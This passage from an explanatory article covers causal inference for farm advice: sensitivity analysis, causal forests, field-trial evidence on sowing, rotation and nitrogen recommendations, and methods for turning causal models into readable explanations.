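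The outcome can also be something other than yield, such as soil carbon. Using data from 70,000 Lithuanian fields, *Causal Effects of Winter Wheat on Soil Organic Carbon Under Climate Variability* (2025) estimates that rotations with winter wheat add an average of 0.44 g of carbon per kilogram of soil, with much smaller gains in warmer and wetter regions. To turn this estimate into advice, someone has to decide how much yield or income a gram of soil carbon is worth.

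### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Kluger and colleagues warn that their narrow confidence intervals cannot reflect possible bias from unmeasured confounders. A confidence interval accounts for random variation between samples, but a hidden confounder would bias the estimate however large the sample. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

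In a simple case, the bias is

bias = γ × δ

where γ is how much the hidden factor adds to yield, and δ is how much more common it is among fields that got the action than among otherwise similar fields that did not. Leaving soil out of the wheat analysis fits this formula. Good soil adds 3 t/ha at the low rate and 2 t/ha at the high rate, or 2.5 on average, and its share is 80 percentage points lower among the heavily fertilised fields. The bias is 2.5 × (−0.8) = −2.0, which turns an effect of 1.5 into −0.5.

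Suppose we have adjusted for soil, but nobody recorded drainage. If good drainage adds 1 t/ha, and 60% of the heavily fertilised poor fields have it compared with 20% of the lightly fertilised ones, the bias is 0.4 t/ha. The true effect on poor soil would then be 1.6 t/ha instead of 2.0, and the high rate would still be profitable. The advice would change only if the bias exceeded 0.8 t/ha, for example if drainage added more than 2 t/ha with the same gap of 40 percentage points. An agronomist can judge whether that is plausible. For comparison, 0.8 t/ha is 40% of the bias caused by soil, a known confounder.

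A recommendation depends on whether the estimated effect is above or below the cost, not just whether it is above or below zero. The advice to use the low rate on good soil is much more fragile than the advice for poor soil, because a bias of only 0.2 in the other direction would reverse it.

Henningsen and colleagues say that published sensitivity-analysis methods generally rest on bold assumptions that are difficult or impossible to check in a given study. They still consider the methods useful if researchers discuss those assumptions and interpret the results carefully. In the drainage example, the analyst assumes that there is one hidden factor and that it adds the same amount at both nitrogen rates.

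Other checks can miss bias from an unrecorded confounder. Sitokonstantinou and colleagues recommend refutation tests, in which the analyst alters the data in a way that should have a predictable result. One test adds a column of random numbers as an extra confounder and checks that the estimate stays about the same. This can expose an unstable model, but the estimate of −0.5 from records without soil would pass easily, because random numbers contain no information about soil. Kluger and colleagues learned more by adding real soil variables to their American data. The results barely changed, so soil is a less likely source of bias there, though farmers' skill could still be one.

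### How interpretable is a causal forest?

Supporters of causal machine learning want advice people can understand, but many of their estimates come from models nobody can follow. For example, when a causal forest of 5,000 trees estimates that fertiliser will add 1.9 t/ha on a field, that figure is an average over 5,000 different groups of similar fields. A reader would learn very little about the result from inspecting any one tree.

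This opacity matters less than it would in a forecasting model. The claim that the high rate adds 2 t/ha on poor soil is clear, and an experiment could refute it however the analyst reached it. Readers can judge much of the argument without seeing inside the forest if they know which covariates the analyst adjusted for, how well the two groups of fields overlapped, and how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the estimate. But Ahrens and colleagues show that reasonable choices of learning method can give different estimates, and readers have no way to see why.

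To make their forests easier to interpret, Kluger and colleagues summarised each one with a linear equation for how the effect of rotation varies with year, rainfall and temperature. This condenses 200 trees into estimates such as how much more a rotation adds in a wet season than in a dry one. They preferred it to Shapley values and partial dependence plots partly because existing software for those methods does not provide confidence intervals. However, a linear equation will miss patterns such as a benefit that peaks at moderate rainfall.

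Kouame and colleagues applied SHAP to three causal forests, so it divided up the estimated effect of fertiliser instead of a yield forecast. This is closer to what a farmer wants to know, but SHAP still explains the model, and the explanations differed between models. The forests' estimates of where fertiliser worked best were largely similar, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. However, the most important covariate was a drought index in two forests and soil aluminium in the third. In plots with adequate moisture, the drought index's SHAP contribution reached about 1.6 t/ha in one forest, 1.1 in another and 0.5 in the third.

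Knowing exactly where fertiliser works would not show why it works there. In trials in Ghana, fertiliser increased maize yields less on soils with more aluminium. Aluminium can damage roots, so this may well be a causal relationship, but the trials randomised fertiliser, not aluminium. Henningsen and colleagues point out that even in an experiment, usually only the randomised variables can support causal claims. The finding is a good reason to expect less from fertiliser on a high-aluminium field. Treating the soil with lime, which makes aluminium less harmful, is a different action, and whether it would improve the response to fertiliser needs a separate estimate.

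## Whether the advice holds up in field trials

A testable claim about an effect may still be wrong, so somebody has to run the experiment. The most direct test would be to assign fields at random to either the recommendation or the farmer's usual practice, then compare profits. Developers of farm software seldom do this because field experiments are slow and expensive, a farmer loses part of the harvest if the result is bad, and the software may have changed by the time the results come in. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, coming from farm records, experiments run for other reasons, and replays of old trials.

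### Sowing cotton on recommended days

Cotton germinates badly in cold soil, so farmers have to judge in April whether the next ten days will be warm. *Evaluating Digital Agriculture Recommendations with Causal Inference* describes a service that made this judgement for a Greek farmers' cooperative in 2021. It applied five temperature rules from the agronomic literature to weather forecasts. For example, the soil should average more than 18 °C for ten days after sowing, and the air should stay above 10 °C for the first five. A daily map on the cooperative's website showed sowing conditions on a scale from 0 (bad) to 3 (all rules satisfied). The recommender used no machine learning or causal model, but the researchers used a causal model afterwards to find out whether the advice worked.

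The forecasts were rough. The team had detailed forecasts for only two and a half days, so they extended them with the trend from a coarser forecast. The five-day forecasts differed from the nearest weather station's readings by an average of 2.4 °C for the daily maximum temperature and 2.75 °C for the minimum. The team had no measurements of soil temperature, which three of the five rules use.

After the harvest, the team had yields for 171 fields. They counted a field as following the advice if its farmer had sown on a day rated 3, whether or not the farmer had looked at the map. By this definition, 51 fields followed the advice and 120 did not. Under the team's causal graph, the back-door criterion required adjusting for the weather on the sowing day, soil moisture, soil texture, organic carbon, the shape of the field and the seed variety. The team did not adjust for crop growth because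 it is a mediator.

They also dropped fields with a propensity score below 0.2 or above 0.8 to ensure overlap. This left 48 of the 51 fields that followed the advice but only 37 of the other 120, so the estimates describe about half of the fields.

| Method | Estimated gain (kg/ha) | 95% confidence interval | Average gain after adding a simulated hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 546 | 211 to 880 | 85 |
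| Matching | 448 | 186 to 760 | 116 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 471 | 138 to 816 | 113 |
| T-learner | 372 | 215 to 528 | Not tested |
| X-learner | 437 | 300 to 574 | Not tested |

Matching compares each field with similar fields in the other group. The T-learner trains a separate yield model on each group and subtracts one prediction from the other, and the X-learner adds a second stage that models the differences. The estimated gains are 12% to 17% of the average yield of 3,145 kg/ha. The agreement between the methods only modestly supports this result, because all five adjust for the same variables and would be biased by any confounder missing from the graph.

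The first three of the four refutation tests would not reveal such a confounder either. When the team shuffled which fields had followed the advice, the effect fell close to zero, as it should. Adding a random variable or removing a random subset of fields barely changed the estimates.

The fourth test simulated hidden confounders of various strengths. On average, the gain fell to between 85 and 116 kg/ha, about a quarter of the original estimate or less. The team counted this as a pass because the effect stayed positive. *Evaluating Digital Tools for Sustainable Agriculture using Causal Inference*, a workshop version of the study by Tsoumas, Giannarakis and colleagues, gives the results for each strength. The gain mostly persisted under moderate confounding but became erratic under strong confounding. The averages depend on which strengths the team chose to simulate, so they aren't corrected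 estimates. To interpret them, we need to know how strong a real hidden confounder might be.

The most obvious possible confounder is the farmer's skill, because farmers who wait for warm soil may also irrigate and weed on time. Tsoumas and colleagues left skill out of the graph because the cooperative's farmers share routines. However, yields ranged from 1,250 to 6,960 kg/ha, so something differed a lot between fields. Suppose careful farmers get 1,000 kg/ha more than the others, and own 70% of the fields where farmers followed the advice but 30% of the rest. The bias would then be 1,000 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 400 kg/ha, nearly the whole estimated gain.

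The cooperative also supplied the previous year's yields for some fields. The sowing day in 2021 cannot have affected the 2020 harvest, so a gap between the two groups in 2020 would have suggested this kind of bias. The paper reports no such comparison.

The trial also covered only one season, which is a serious limitation. The farmers sowed between early April and early May, and fields sown on the same day had nearly the same weather. The 171 fields therefore provide far fewer than 171 independent tests of the rules, and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to farms with other routines. Their description of the service as a "provably valuable tool" is too strong for this evidence.

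The estimate, even if it is right, is the average effect of sowing on a day that satisfies all the rules instead of on one that doesn't, so it does not explain any single recommendation. If a farmer asks why today has a low rating, the answer comes from the rules, for example that the soil will be too cold next week. The study did not estimate how much yield that farmer would lose by sowing today anyway, or which of the five rules matter most.

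The estimate also isn't the effect of having the service, because some farmers would have sowed on a warm day without it. To measure that effect, researchers have to offer the service to only some farmers. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised the rollout of a digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India.

### Satellite estimates and randomised experiments

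An estimate from observational data is easier to judge when there are also experiments on the same practice. *Combining randomized field experiments with observational satellite data* (Kluger, Owen and Lobell, 2021) makes this comparison for crop rotation in the American Midwest. It uses a causal forest fitted to satellite data from 180,000 points in nine states, and 11 randomised experiments with 89 site-years of yields. Both sources give estimates of how much higher maize yields are after soybeans than after maize.

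For each experiment, they then predicted the average gain without using that experiment's own results.

| Basis for the prediction | Typical error (t/ha) |
|---|---|
| Satellite causal forest alone | 0.99 |
| The nearest other experiment | 0.97 |
| All the other experiments | 0.84 |
| All the other experiments and early-season rainfall | 0.77 |
| Satellite causal forest, corrected using the other experiments | 0.73 |

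Ten experiments thus predicted the eleventh better than 180,000 satellite points did. Combining the two sources worked best, though only slightly better than adding rainfall to the experiments. With all 11 experiments, the correction was

corrected gain = 0.58 + 1.75 × satellite estimate

in tonnes per hectare. The corrected gains averaged 1.02 t/ha, which means that the uncorrected ones averaged only about 0.25 t/ha. Both numbers in the formula are uncertain (the 95% interval for the 1.75 runs from 0.37 to 3.12), but the satellite analysis clearly found too small a benefit compared with the experiments.

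One likely reason is that errors in the crop maps blur the difference between rotated and unrotated fields. Another is that farmers tend to use less fertiliser on maize after soybeans, while the experimental comparisons used the same amount on both plots. For soybean yields, the satellite and experimental estimates differed by only 0.003 t/ha on average. This fits the fertiliser explanation, because soybeans need little nitrogen fertiliser, but only three experiments had the necessary data.

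The experiments overstate the yield gain for a farmer who would cut fertiliser on maize after soybeans. They can also miss other changes that come with a practice on real farms. Kluger, Di Tommaso and Lobell (2025) estimated that American winter wheat yields much less after soybeans than after wheat, in *Evaluating crop rotations around the world using satellite imagery*, a version of the four-country rotation study. An experiment in Ontario had found the opposite. Farmers often harvest soybeans too late to sow the next wheat crop early, but as far as the researchers know, the Ontario experiment used the same planting date for both plots. The site was also rainy, so soybeans' effect on soil water may matter less there. A farmer planning a rotation has to take the later sowing into account.

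The correction formula rescales every satellite estimate in the same way, so it can't change which places seem to benefit most. If farmers cut fertiliser more in some regions than in others, the corrected map could still show the wrong places as benefiting most.

### Accurate yields, conflicting fertiliser rates

Recommending a fertiliser rate is harder than recommending a rotation, because it requires knowing the slope of the yield curve. Tanaka, Heuvelink and colleagues (2024), in *Can machine learning models provide accurate fertilizer recommendations?*, used an experiment on a Japanese wheat farm in which machinery applied different rates to different parts of the fields. They divided the fields into 970 small squares and trained four kinds of model on each of the 255 possible combinations of eight soil measurements, for a total of 1,020 models.

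The models generally predicted yields well, and random forests did best, but the recommended rates varied widely. For the fertiliser applied before sowing, average recommendations from the random forests ranged from 270 to 427 kg/ha across the fields, while those from the neural networks ranged from 348 to 538. At some spots, the recommendations clustered at the lowest and highest rates the researchers allowed. This can happen when the predicted profit is nearly the same at every rate, because a slight slope in the profit curve then puts the best rate at one end of the range. Averaging these recommendations would give a middle rate that few of the models recommended.

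The predicted profit gain from varying the rate within the fields ranged from $150 to $660 per hectare, depending on the model. Two reasonable models could therefore lead a farmer to opposite decisions about buying the machinery.

The study cannot show which models were right, because nobody can observe the best rate for a small square of field. But models that recommend very different rates for the same square can't all be right, however well they predict yields. The random forests gave the most consistent rates, but Tanaka and colleagues warn against concluding that those rates were the best.

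This disagreement probably arose because the models were fitted to predict yields, not to estimate the effect of fertiliser, and yields varied a lot even among squares with the same fertiliser rate. Farmers putting more fertiliser on poor soil cannot explain it, because the experiment set the rates.

### Nitrogen advice for English wheat

RB209, the UK's standard fertiliser guide, bases its nitrogen rates on fixed classes of soil and rainfall. For six commercial wheat fields in England between 2010 and 2012, it recommended 190 to 210 kg/ha of nitrogen, while the measured best rates ranged from 10 to 322 kg/ha. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these fields to argue for advice that adapts to the farm and the season.

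Their system predicts wheat yields at 0, 144 and 288 kg/ha of nitrogen from the previous crop, the variety, the soil and the weather, then fits a curve through the three yields and recommends the most profitable rate. The team tested it on 53 seasons of the Broadbalk experiment, predicting each season from the other 52. The standard deviation of the error rose from 0.60 t/ha without nitrogen to 1.49 t/ha at 288 kg/ha, where accuracy mattered most. If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, the recommended rate is where the slope of the curve falls to 5. Even if the prediction at 144 kg/ha were exact, an error of 1.49 t/ha at 288 kg/ha would change the average slope between those rates by about 10 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen.

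The team scored 13 versions of the system by how much profit their recommended rates lost compared with the best rate on each measured curve. Changes meant to improve the predictions cut this loss by at most 6%, and most increased it. The best version relied less on the predictions. It moved each predicted curve towards the long-run average for that part of the experiment, more strongly when the prediction was uncertain, and then shifted the recommended rate by a constant learned from other seasons. This reduced the loss by 24%, from 0.080 to 0.061 t/ha, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.65).

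The team also tested the same correction at Woburn, another long-running experiment, which they had not used for training. It also reduced the typical loss there by 24%, again without statistical significance (p = 0.79). In August 2026, Wang and Yang had reported a 43% reduction at Woburn (p = 0.034) and called it the strongest evidence for the correction, but that evidence looks much weaker after the November analysis.

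These replays probably also make the system look better than it is, because its inputs include rainfall and temperature up to July, which are not yet known when it gives its advice at sowing.

RB209 was hard to beat in these tests, despite its poor record on the six fields. At price ratios up to 6, Wang and Yang found that all six of their models lost more profit than the guide. Across all the price ratios they tried, the median loss was 0.035 t/ha for RB209 and 0.070 t/ha for the machine-learning model alone. Moderate errors reduced profit only slightly. The median loss was 0.023 t/ha for missing the best rate by 20 kg/ha and 0.052 t/ha for missing it by 30 kg/ha, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A fixed rate that suits an average season at one site can do well by this measure but badly on farms whose best rate is very different.

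In the 2024–2025 season, Wang and colleagues tested the system's unadjusted advice against nitrogen programmes set by agronomists in five field trials. Yields did not differ significantly in any of them. In the trial with the largest reported saving, at the commercial site C1, the system's nitrogen rate was 197 kg/ha and the agronomists' was 320 kg/ha. The yield was 0.36 t/ha lower at the system's rate. Even if that difference was real, the 123 kg/ha of nitrogen saved would have been worth more than the lost grain if a kilogram of nitrogen cost more than 2.9 times as much as a kilogram of grain.

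However, this result is weak evidence about the model's quality. Yields in the same field levelled off above about 150 kg/ha of nitrogen, so applying 200 kg/ha everywhere would have done about as well. The trial mainly shows that the agronomists' programme used more nitrogen than the crop needed.

The lower nitrogen rates also affected the protein content of the grain. Milling wheat typically needs 13% protein.

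| Trial | Season | Protein with the system's advice (%) | Protein with standard practice (%) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial site C1 | 2024–2025 | 14.08 | 14.90 | No |
| Commercial site C2 | 2024–2025 | 11.46 | 12.22 | Yes |
| University site H1 | 2024–2025 | 10.15 | 12.12 | Yes |
| University site H2 | 2024–2025 | 9.40 | 10.58 | Yes |
| University site H3 | 2024–2025 | 10.33 | 11.75 | Yes |
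| C1, adjusted advice | 2025–2026 | 12.90 | 13.33 | No |
| C2, adjusted advice | 2025–2026 | 14.16 | 13.90 | No |

In the first season, four of the five trials were already below the 13% threshold under standard practice, and the advice did not bring the fifth below it. In the second season, a language model revised the timing and size of the doses when growers reported problems, and an agronomist checked each revision. The protein differences were smaller, but at C1 the average with the advice fell just below the threshold, while the average under standard practice stayed above it.

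It is unclear how much the revisions helped with protein. They kept a late dose of nitrogen, which may have raised protein, but the system also saved less nitrogen than in the year before. In the first season at C1, protein fell by 0.67 percentage points per 100 kg of nitrogen saved, and in the second it fell by 0.61. These similar rates suggest that the smaller saving explains most of the improvement there.

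The team logged 18 reasons for revising the advice during the 2025–2026 season, on two farms and in the two trials. Six were about weather delays, four about machinery, four about costs and three about protein. The remaining one was a mistake the agronomist caught, in which the language model applied the logic for animal-feed wheat to milling wheat. Wang and colleagues stress that the other 17 were practical constraints and that none concerned the predicted response to nitrogen.

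This is good evidence that farmers need advice they can carry out, but it isn't evidence that the predicted response was right. Growers can't spot a yield curve that is too steep the way they can spot a field that is too wet for a tractor. The rules also prevented the language model from raising the season's nitrogen total, so it could not have responded to a crop that needed more. On the feed-wheat farm, the total fell by 18.2% after the grower asked for a recalculation with RB209 for that soil, which looks very much like a correction to the estimated nitrogen need.

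### What the experimental nitrogen rates supply

The wheat system's advice depends on a causal claim about how more nitrogen would affect yield. The system has no causal graph, but the experiment supports this claim because each Broadbalk plot has a fixed nitrogen rate that does not depend on the season's conditions. If the plots are otherwise comparable, the average yield at 144 kg/ha estimates E[Y | do(N = 144)], and an ordinary predictive model trained on such yields learns the effect of nitrogen. With ordinary farm records, the team would have needed a causal graph to work out which of the farmers' reasons for choosing a rate to adjust for.

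Even with fixed rates, any initial soil differences between plots would bias the results every year. Because each plot gets the same rate year after year, the yield at zero comes from soil that has long gone without nitrogen fertiliser. A farmer who skips fertiliser for one season will probably lose less yield than the experiment suggests.

The experiment also can't show whether its curves apply to a farm with different soil and weather. Judging that requires knowing what changes the response to nitrogen, and a causal graph is a good place to record this. A graph could also have drawn attention to protein. Nitrogen raises protein, which affects the price of milling wheat, so nitrogen can affect profit even when yield stays the same. The system's formula for choosing a rate includes only yield and the cost of nitrogen.

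### Causal against predictive advice

No published field trial seems to have compared a causal recommender with a predictive one on the same farms. In the closest comparison, a simulation study by Kakimoto, Mieno and colleagues, causal forests found the most profitable nitrogen rates more accurately than yield-prediction models did. Arya and colleagues used real trial plots, but they compared ways of choosing among fertiliser programmes and did not include soil or weather. Takashi Tanaka, who led the Japanese study, has since reviewed more than a hundred studies relevant to on-farm experiments. According to Aarhus University's *When the field becomes the laboratory*, causal machine learning can improve estimates of effects, but its methods are still developing and no algorithm is best in every setting.

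A direct trial would be difficult partly because moderate errors reduce profit so little. Suppose one recommender is exactly right and another is off by 30 kg/ha. The second loses about 0.05 t/ha by the Broadbalk figures. If unrelated factors give the difference in profit between neighbouring strips a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha, a trial would need (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.05)² = 784 pairs of strips for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level.

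The trial is feasible if it focuses on fields where the recommendations differ widely. An error of 100 kg/ha would reduce yield by nearly 0.6 t/ha if the same pattern held that far from the best rate, and about ten pairs of strips would be enough to detect that loss. Each field should also have strips with a range of nitrogen rates, as in the English trials. Otherwise, a recommender could do better in the trial just by recommending less nitrogen on fields where almost any rate would produce the same yield.

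## Turning a causal model into an explanation a person can read

Suppose an adviser trusts the estimates for the two-soil wheat district and recommends the high nitrogen rate on poor soil, where the extra nitrogen adds 2.0 t/ha and costs the equivalent of 1.2 t/ha of grain. The farmer asks why. A complete answer would be the whole causal model, with every arrow, equation and assumption, but hardly anyone would read it. So the adviser, or a program, has to work out which comparison the farmer has in mind and find the paths from nitrogen to yield. It then has to leave out what the farmer already knows or doesn't need, add the size and uncertainty of the effects, and put the result into words or a picture.

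### Choosing the comparison and the causes

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. One of the main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without mentioning the alternative. The same nitrogen advice needs a different answer for each alternative:

- Why the high rate and not the low one? The extra nitrogen adds 2.0 t/ha and costs only 1.2.
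- Why on my field and not on my neighbour's? The neighbour has good soil, where the extra nitrogen adds only 1.0 t/ha.
- Why this year and not last year? The soil hasn't changed, so the reason is probably the price of nitrogen or grain.

*Explainable AI* (2017) notes that "why this rather than that?" is often easier to answer than a bare "why?", because the answer only has to cover the difference between two cases. An adviser can justify the high rate over the low one without knowing why wheat on poor soil yields 5 t/ha.

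The candidate reasons come from the causal graph, in which an action affects an outcome along the paths that follow the arrows from one to the other. In the leaf-nitrogen example, 0.6 of the 1.0 t/ha gain came through leaf nitrogen. Soil also belongs in the explanation because it changes the size of the effect, even though it is not on any path from nitrogen to yield. The arrow from soil to nitrogen does not belong in the explanation, because it represents local farmers' decision to put more nitrogen on poor soil, not what the nitrogen does.

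Miller also found that people rarely expect an explanation to give all the causes of an event. They pick one or two, and cognitive biases influence the choice. An adviser should therefore be brief, but copying the way people choose causes risks leaving out background details that the advice depends on, such as the assumption that fertilised and unfertilised fields were otherwise alike.

Miller also found that citing a cause works better as an explanation than citing a probability or a statistical pattern. An explanation can cite a cause without hiding uncertainty, as in "Nitrogen adds between 1.4 and 2.6 t/ha."

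### Explaining what the listener does not know

What to leave out depends on the listener. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, build this into a formal definition. They describe a listener's knowledge as a set K of contexts, where each context is one way the background facts might be. A fact X = x explains an outcome to this listener if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every context in K, so the listener takes it as established.
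2. In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome.
3. No smaller part of X = x would be enough.
4. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the listener doesn't yet know whether it is true.

Roughly, a sufficient cause is a fact without which the outcome would not have happened, at least under some settings of the other variables.

An explanation should tell people the relevant facts they don't already know. Halpern and Pearl use an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear that he worked with it for years, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer. Similarly, a farmer in the wheat district who knows that extra nitrogen pays only on poor soil, but has never had the soil tested, needs the test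 result. A farmer who knows the soil is poor needs the estimated effect of nitrogen there.

Halpern and Pearl extend their definition to cover uncertainty about the causal model by pairing a piece of causal information with a fact in each explanation. Condition 4 still requires that the listener not already know the fact, so strictly speaking the extended definition doesn't cover a listener who lacks only the causal information.

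They also allow partial explanations. Victoria has a tan, and she went to the Canary Islands. The trip doesn't fully explain the tan, since it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny, given the tan and the trip, the trip is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. A farmer might credit a good harvest to a spring dose of nitrogen, but believe there is a 20% chance that rain washed the dose away and something else produced the harvest. The dose then has a goodness of 0.8.

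The falling barometer scores zero as an explanation of rain on their measure of explanatory power, but it scores high on Gärdenfors's measure, which uses only probabilities.

K is hard for software to determine because a program seldom has information about what a particular farmer knows. Halpern and Pearl also say that their definition does not settle how to choose between an explanation that is more likely to be true and one that would explain more, so the program's designer has to make that choice.

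### Structural Causal Explanations

*Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm, Structural Causal Explanations, that turns a causal graph into sentences. Each arrow in the graph has a number for the direction and size of the effect. The paper's example is Hans, a 93-year-old patient whose mobility score is 26.2, compared with an average of 35.6. In the graph, age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility.

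Asked why Hans's mobility is bad, the algorithm first checks that it is below average. It then works backwards from mobility, applying the same rules to each arrow until it reaches variables with no causes in the graph. Dhami and Kersting (2025), in *Causal Explanations Over Time*, restate the rules in a form that amounts to checking the sign of

a × (x − average of X) × (y − average of Y)

for an arrow from X to Y with effect a. If the product is positive, X helps explain why Y is high or low, and the sentence gets a "because". If it is negative, X pushed the other way, and the sentence gets an "although". When a variable has several causes, the 2021 version adds "mostly" to the one with the largest effect.

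| Arrow | Effect | Hans's value for the cause | Hans's value for the result | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health → mobility | Positive | Below average | Below average | Because |
| Age → health | Negative | Above average | Below average | Because (mostly) |
| Food habits → health | Positive | Above average | Below average | Although |

The finished explanation is that Hans has trouble moving because of poor health, which is mostly due to old age, although he eats well.

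The same rules work well on the wheat district. A poor field with the high nitrogen rate yields 7 t/ha, below the average of 7.45 for all 200 fields. The rules produce the explanation "The yield is low because the soil is poor, although the nitrogen rate is high." For the same field, the high rate had a negative SHAP score in the nitrogen-only forecaster.

But this sentence doesn't answer the farmer's question, because it compares the field with the average field instead of comparing the high rate with the low one. The algorithm also uses one number per arrow, but the advice depends on nitrogen having a larger effect on poor soil than on good. Dhami and Kersting acknowledge that the method is suited to linear models, which leave out such differences.

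The word "because" can also mislead when a cause works along several paths. In the equations for Dhami and Kersting's simulated patients, each extra year of age directly lowers health by 0.2 but improves food habits by 0.5, and each point of food habits raises health by 0.6. If we ignore the carry-over from one year to the next, the total effect of a year is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1, so ageing improves these patients' health overall. The explanation "health is poor because of old age" correctly describes the direct effect, but many readers would take it as a claim about the total effect, which is what a farmer needs to know when choosing a nitrogen rate.

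The quality of the explanations depends on the quality of the graph. When Zečević and colleagues used a graph that a discovery algorithm had learned from data, the resulting explanation was that Hans's health was poor mainly because of his good food habits. An advantage of putting a graph into words is that a doctor would notice this error at once, though a wrong arrow that sounds plausible would be much harder to notice. The method also doesn't cover hidden confounders.

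The 2025 version adds time, so that Hans's mobility can depend on his mobility the year before. The number of reasons grows quickly as a result. Dhami and Kersting limit it by keeping only effects above a chosen size, or only the largest few, and by stopping after a set number of steps back. They also write a separate sentence for each variable instead of one long nested sentence. They tried this on simulated patients and a simple computer game. Neither paper shows that readers understand the sentences. The 2021 paper's survey of 22 people was about which everyday factors affect which others, not whether the explanations helped them.

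### CoNS-Explorer: two texts from one list of facts

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested worded explanations on people. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, starts from a causal model that researchers have already reviewed, and works in six steps:

1. Check that the graph has no loops and that its units and values are valid.
2. Carry out a fixed intervention, such as raising private tutoring from 5.23 to 10 hours a week, and update only the variables that it affects.
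3. Record the arrows, their directions, the values before and after, the variables that did not change, and the limits of the model in a single list of facts.
4. Generate either a direct explanation or a story from this list.
5. Use fixed rules to check the text for wrong numbers or directions, missing facts and unsupported causal claims.
6. Have researchers check that the story reads naturally and does not present its fictional setting as a real-world guarantee.

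The direct explanation describes the variables and their relationships. The story turns the same facts into a sequence of events with a fictional character and a goal. Both texts come from the same list of facts, so a difference in how well people understand them can't be due to different facts.

In the first experiment, 240 Chinese-speaking adults saw causal graphs about tutoring and interest rates and answered six questions. Half got direct explanations and half got stories. Those with direct explanations answered 87.9% of the questions correctly, and those with stories 91.5%. In the planned main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with stories, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the effect could be large in either direction. Another analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.89, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.48. Deng and colleagues describe the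 overall effect as positive but modest. Given the main result, it is safer to say they found no reliable overall difference.

The questions were too easy to reveal much, since 76.7% of participants got all six right. Stories seemed to help most with questions about adjusting for a mediator, where accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher, but there were only two such questions and the main statistical model did not confirm the gain. Participants with stories felt more present in the situation but trusted the model no more than the others. Everyone saw the graph and some text, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adding text to a graph helps.

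The second study is closer to the farmer's situation because one of its three models was about nitrogen for rice. More nitrogen can raise the yield but can also make the plants leafier and more likely to fall over, which farmers call lodging. Participants had to judge how the yield changes as nitrogen increases, and how the meaning of the effect changes if lodging is held fixed. The 24 participants had at least an undergraduate education but little or no training in causal inference. They could change the values in the graph and switch freely between the graph, the direct text and the story while the researchers recorded them.

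All 24 participants used the graph or its numbers and colours to work out the structure, usually by changing one variable and following the arrows. Twenty described switching to another source when they were unsure. The graph showed that two variables were connected, but often not whether the effect was positive or negative, or which of two competing paths mattered more. Twenty participants used the direct text to check points like these. Stories were more useful for unfamiliar mechanisms. One participant didn't understand how leaf area was related to lodging until the story described the leaves growing too large and the rice falling over.

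Text also had drawbacks. Twenty-two participants complained about its length, repetition or jargon, and seven found the stories distracting. When asked about an ideal explanation, 21 wanted it in layers or on demand, for example a graph or short conclusion first, then details if they needed them.

This suggests that a farm adviser should show the graph and a one-sentence answer, and make the direct text and story available with a click. But the study was small, its participants were exploring teaching examples with no money at stake, and it had no comparison with a fixed format. It showed how people used the sources but did not show that switching between them led to better answers. Experiments on simple and complex diagrams test more directly whether such displays improve decisions. A story may also persuade people of a false causal claim.

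### Three explanations of the same advice

To attach uncertainty to the wheat advice, suppose that yields on poor soil vary between fields with the same nitrogen rate by a standard deviation of 0.9 t/ha. The standard error of the 2.0 t/ha gain is then 0.9 × √(1/90 + 1/10) = 0.3, because 90 poor fields got the high rate and 10 got the low one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6 t/ha. An adviser could then explain the recommendation in at least three ways:

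- Correlational: "Use the high rate. On poor soil in this district, fields with the high rate averaged 7 t/ha and fields with the low rate averaged 5."
- Causal, without uncertainty: "Use the high rate. On poor soil like yours, it will add 2 t/ha compared with the low rate, and the extra nitrogen costs the same as 1.2 t/ha of grain."
- Causal, with its assumptions: "Use the high rate. On poor soil like yours, we estimate that it adds about 2 t/ha compared with the low rate, and probably between 1.4 and 2.6. It pays if it adds more than 1.2. We compared 90 fields at the high rate with only 10 at the low rate, and assumed that they were otherwise alike. If the 10 were badly drained, for example, the real gain is smaller."

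The farmer can check the correlational version against the district's records, but can't test it by experiment. Even if the farmer tried both rates and found no difference, last year's field averages would still be correct. A farmer could easily expect a gain of 2 t/ha after reading the statement, although it doesn't predict one.

The causal version without uncertainty makes a claim that the farmer can test by applying both rates in neighbouring strips. If the difference between neighbouring strips has a standard deviation of 0.5 t/ha, about six pairs would usually be enough to tell a gain of 2.0 t/ha from the break-even gain of 1.2. The farmer can also redo the calculation with new prices. The high rate stops paying if nitrogen becomes two-thirds more expensive relative to grain. But the farmer can't tell whether the 2 t/ha figure comes from a large trial or from ten unusual fields, and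 may reject the whole approach if the first strip gains only 1.5 t/ha.

The version with assumptions lets the farmer check the reasoning before risking a harvest. A local farmer may well know who owns the ten low-rate fields and whether they are wet, and the confidence interval would not reflect a difference in drainage. The extra sentences take longer to read, so an adviser could put the first three on the screen and the rest one click away.

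None of the three versions explains why poor soil responds more to nitrogen. The adviser could add that poor soil supplies little nitrogen of its own. This is plausible, but soil can be poor for other reasons, and the wheat data include no test of this explanation.

### When a language model writes "because"

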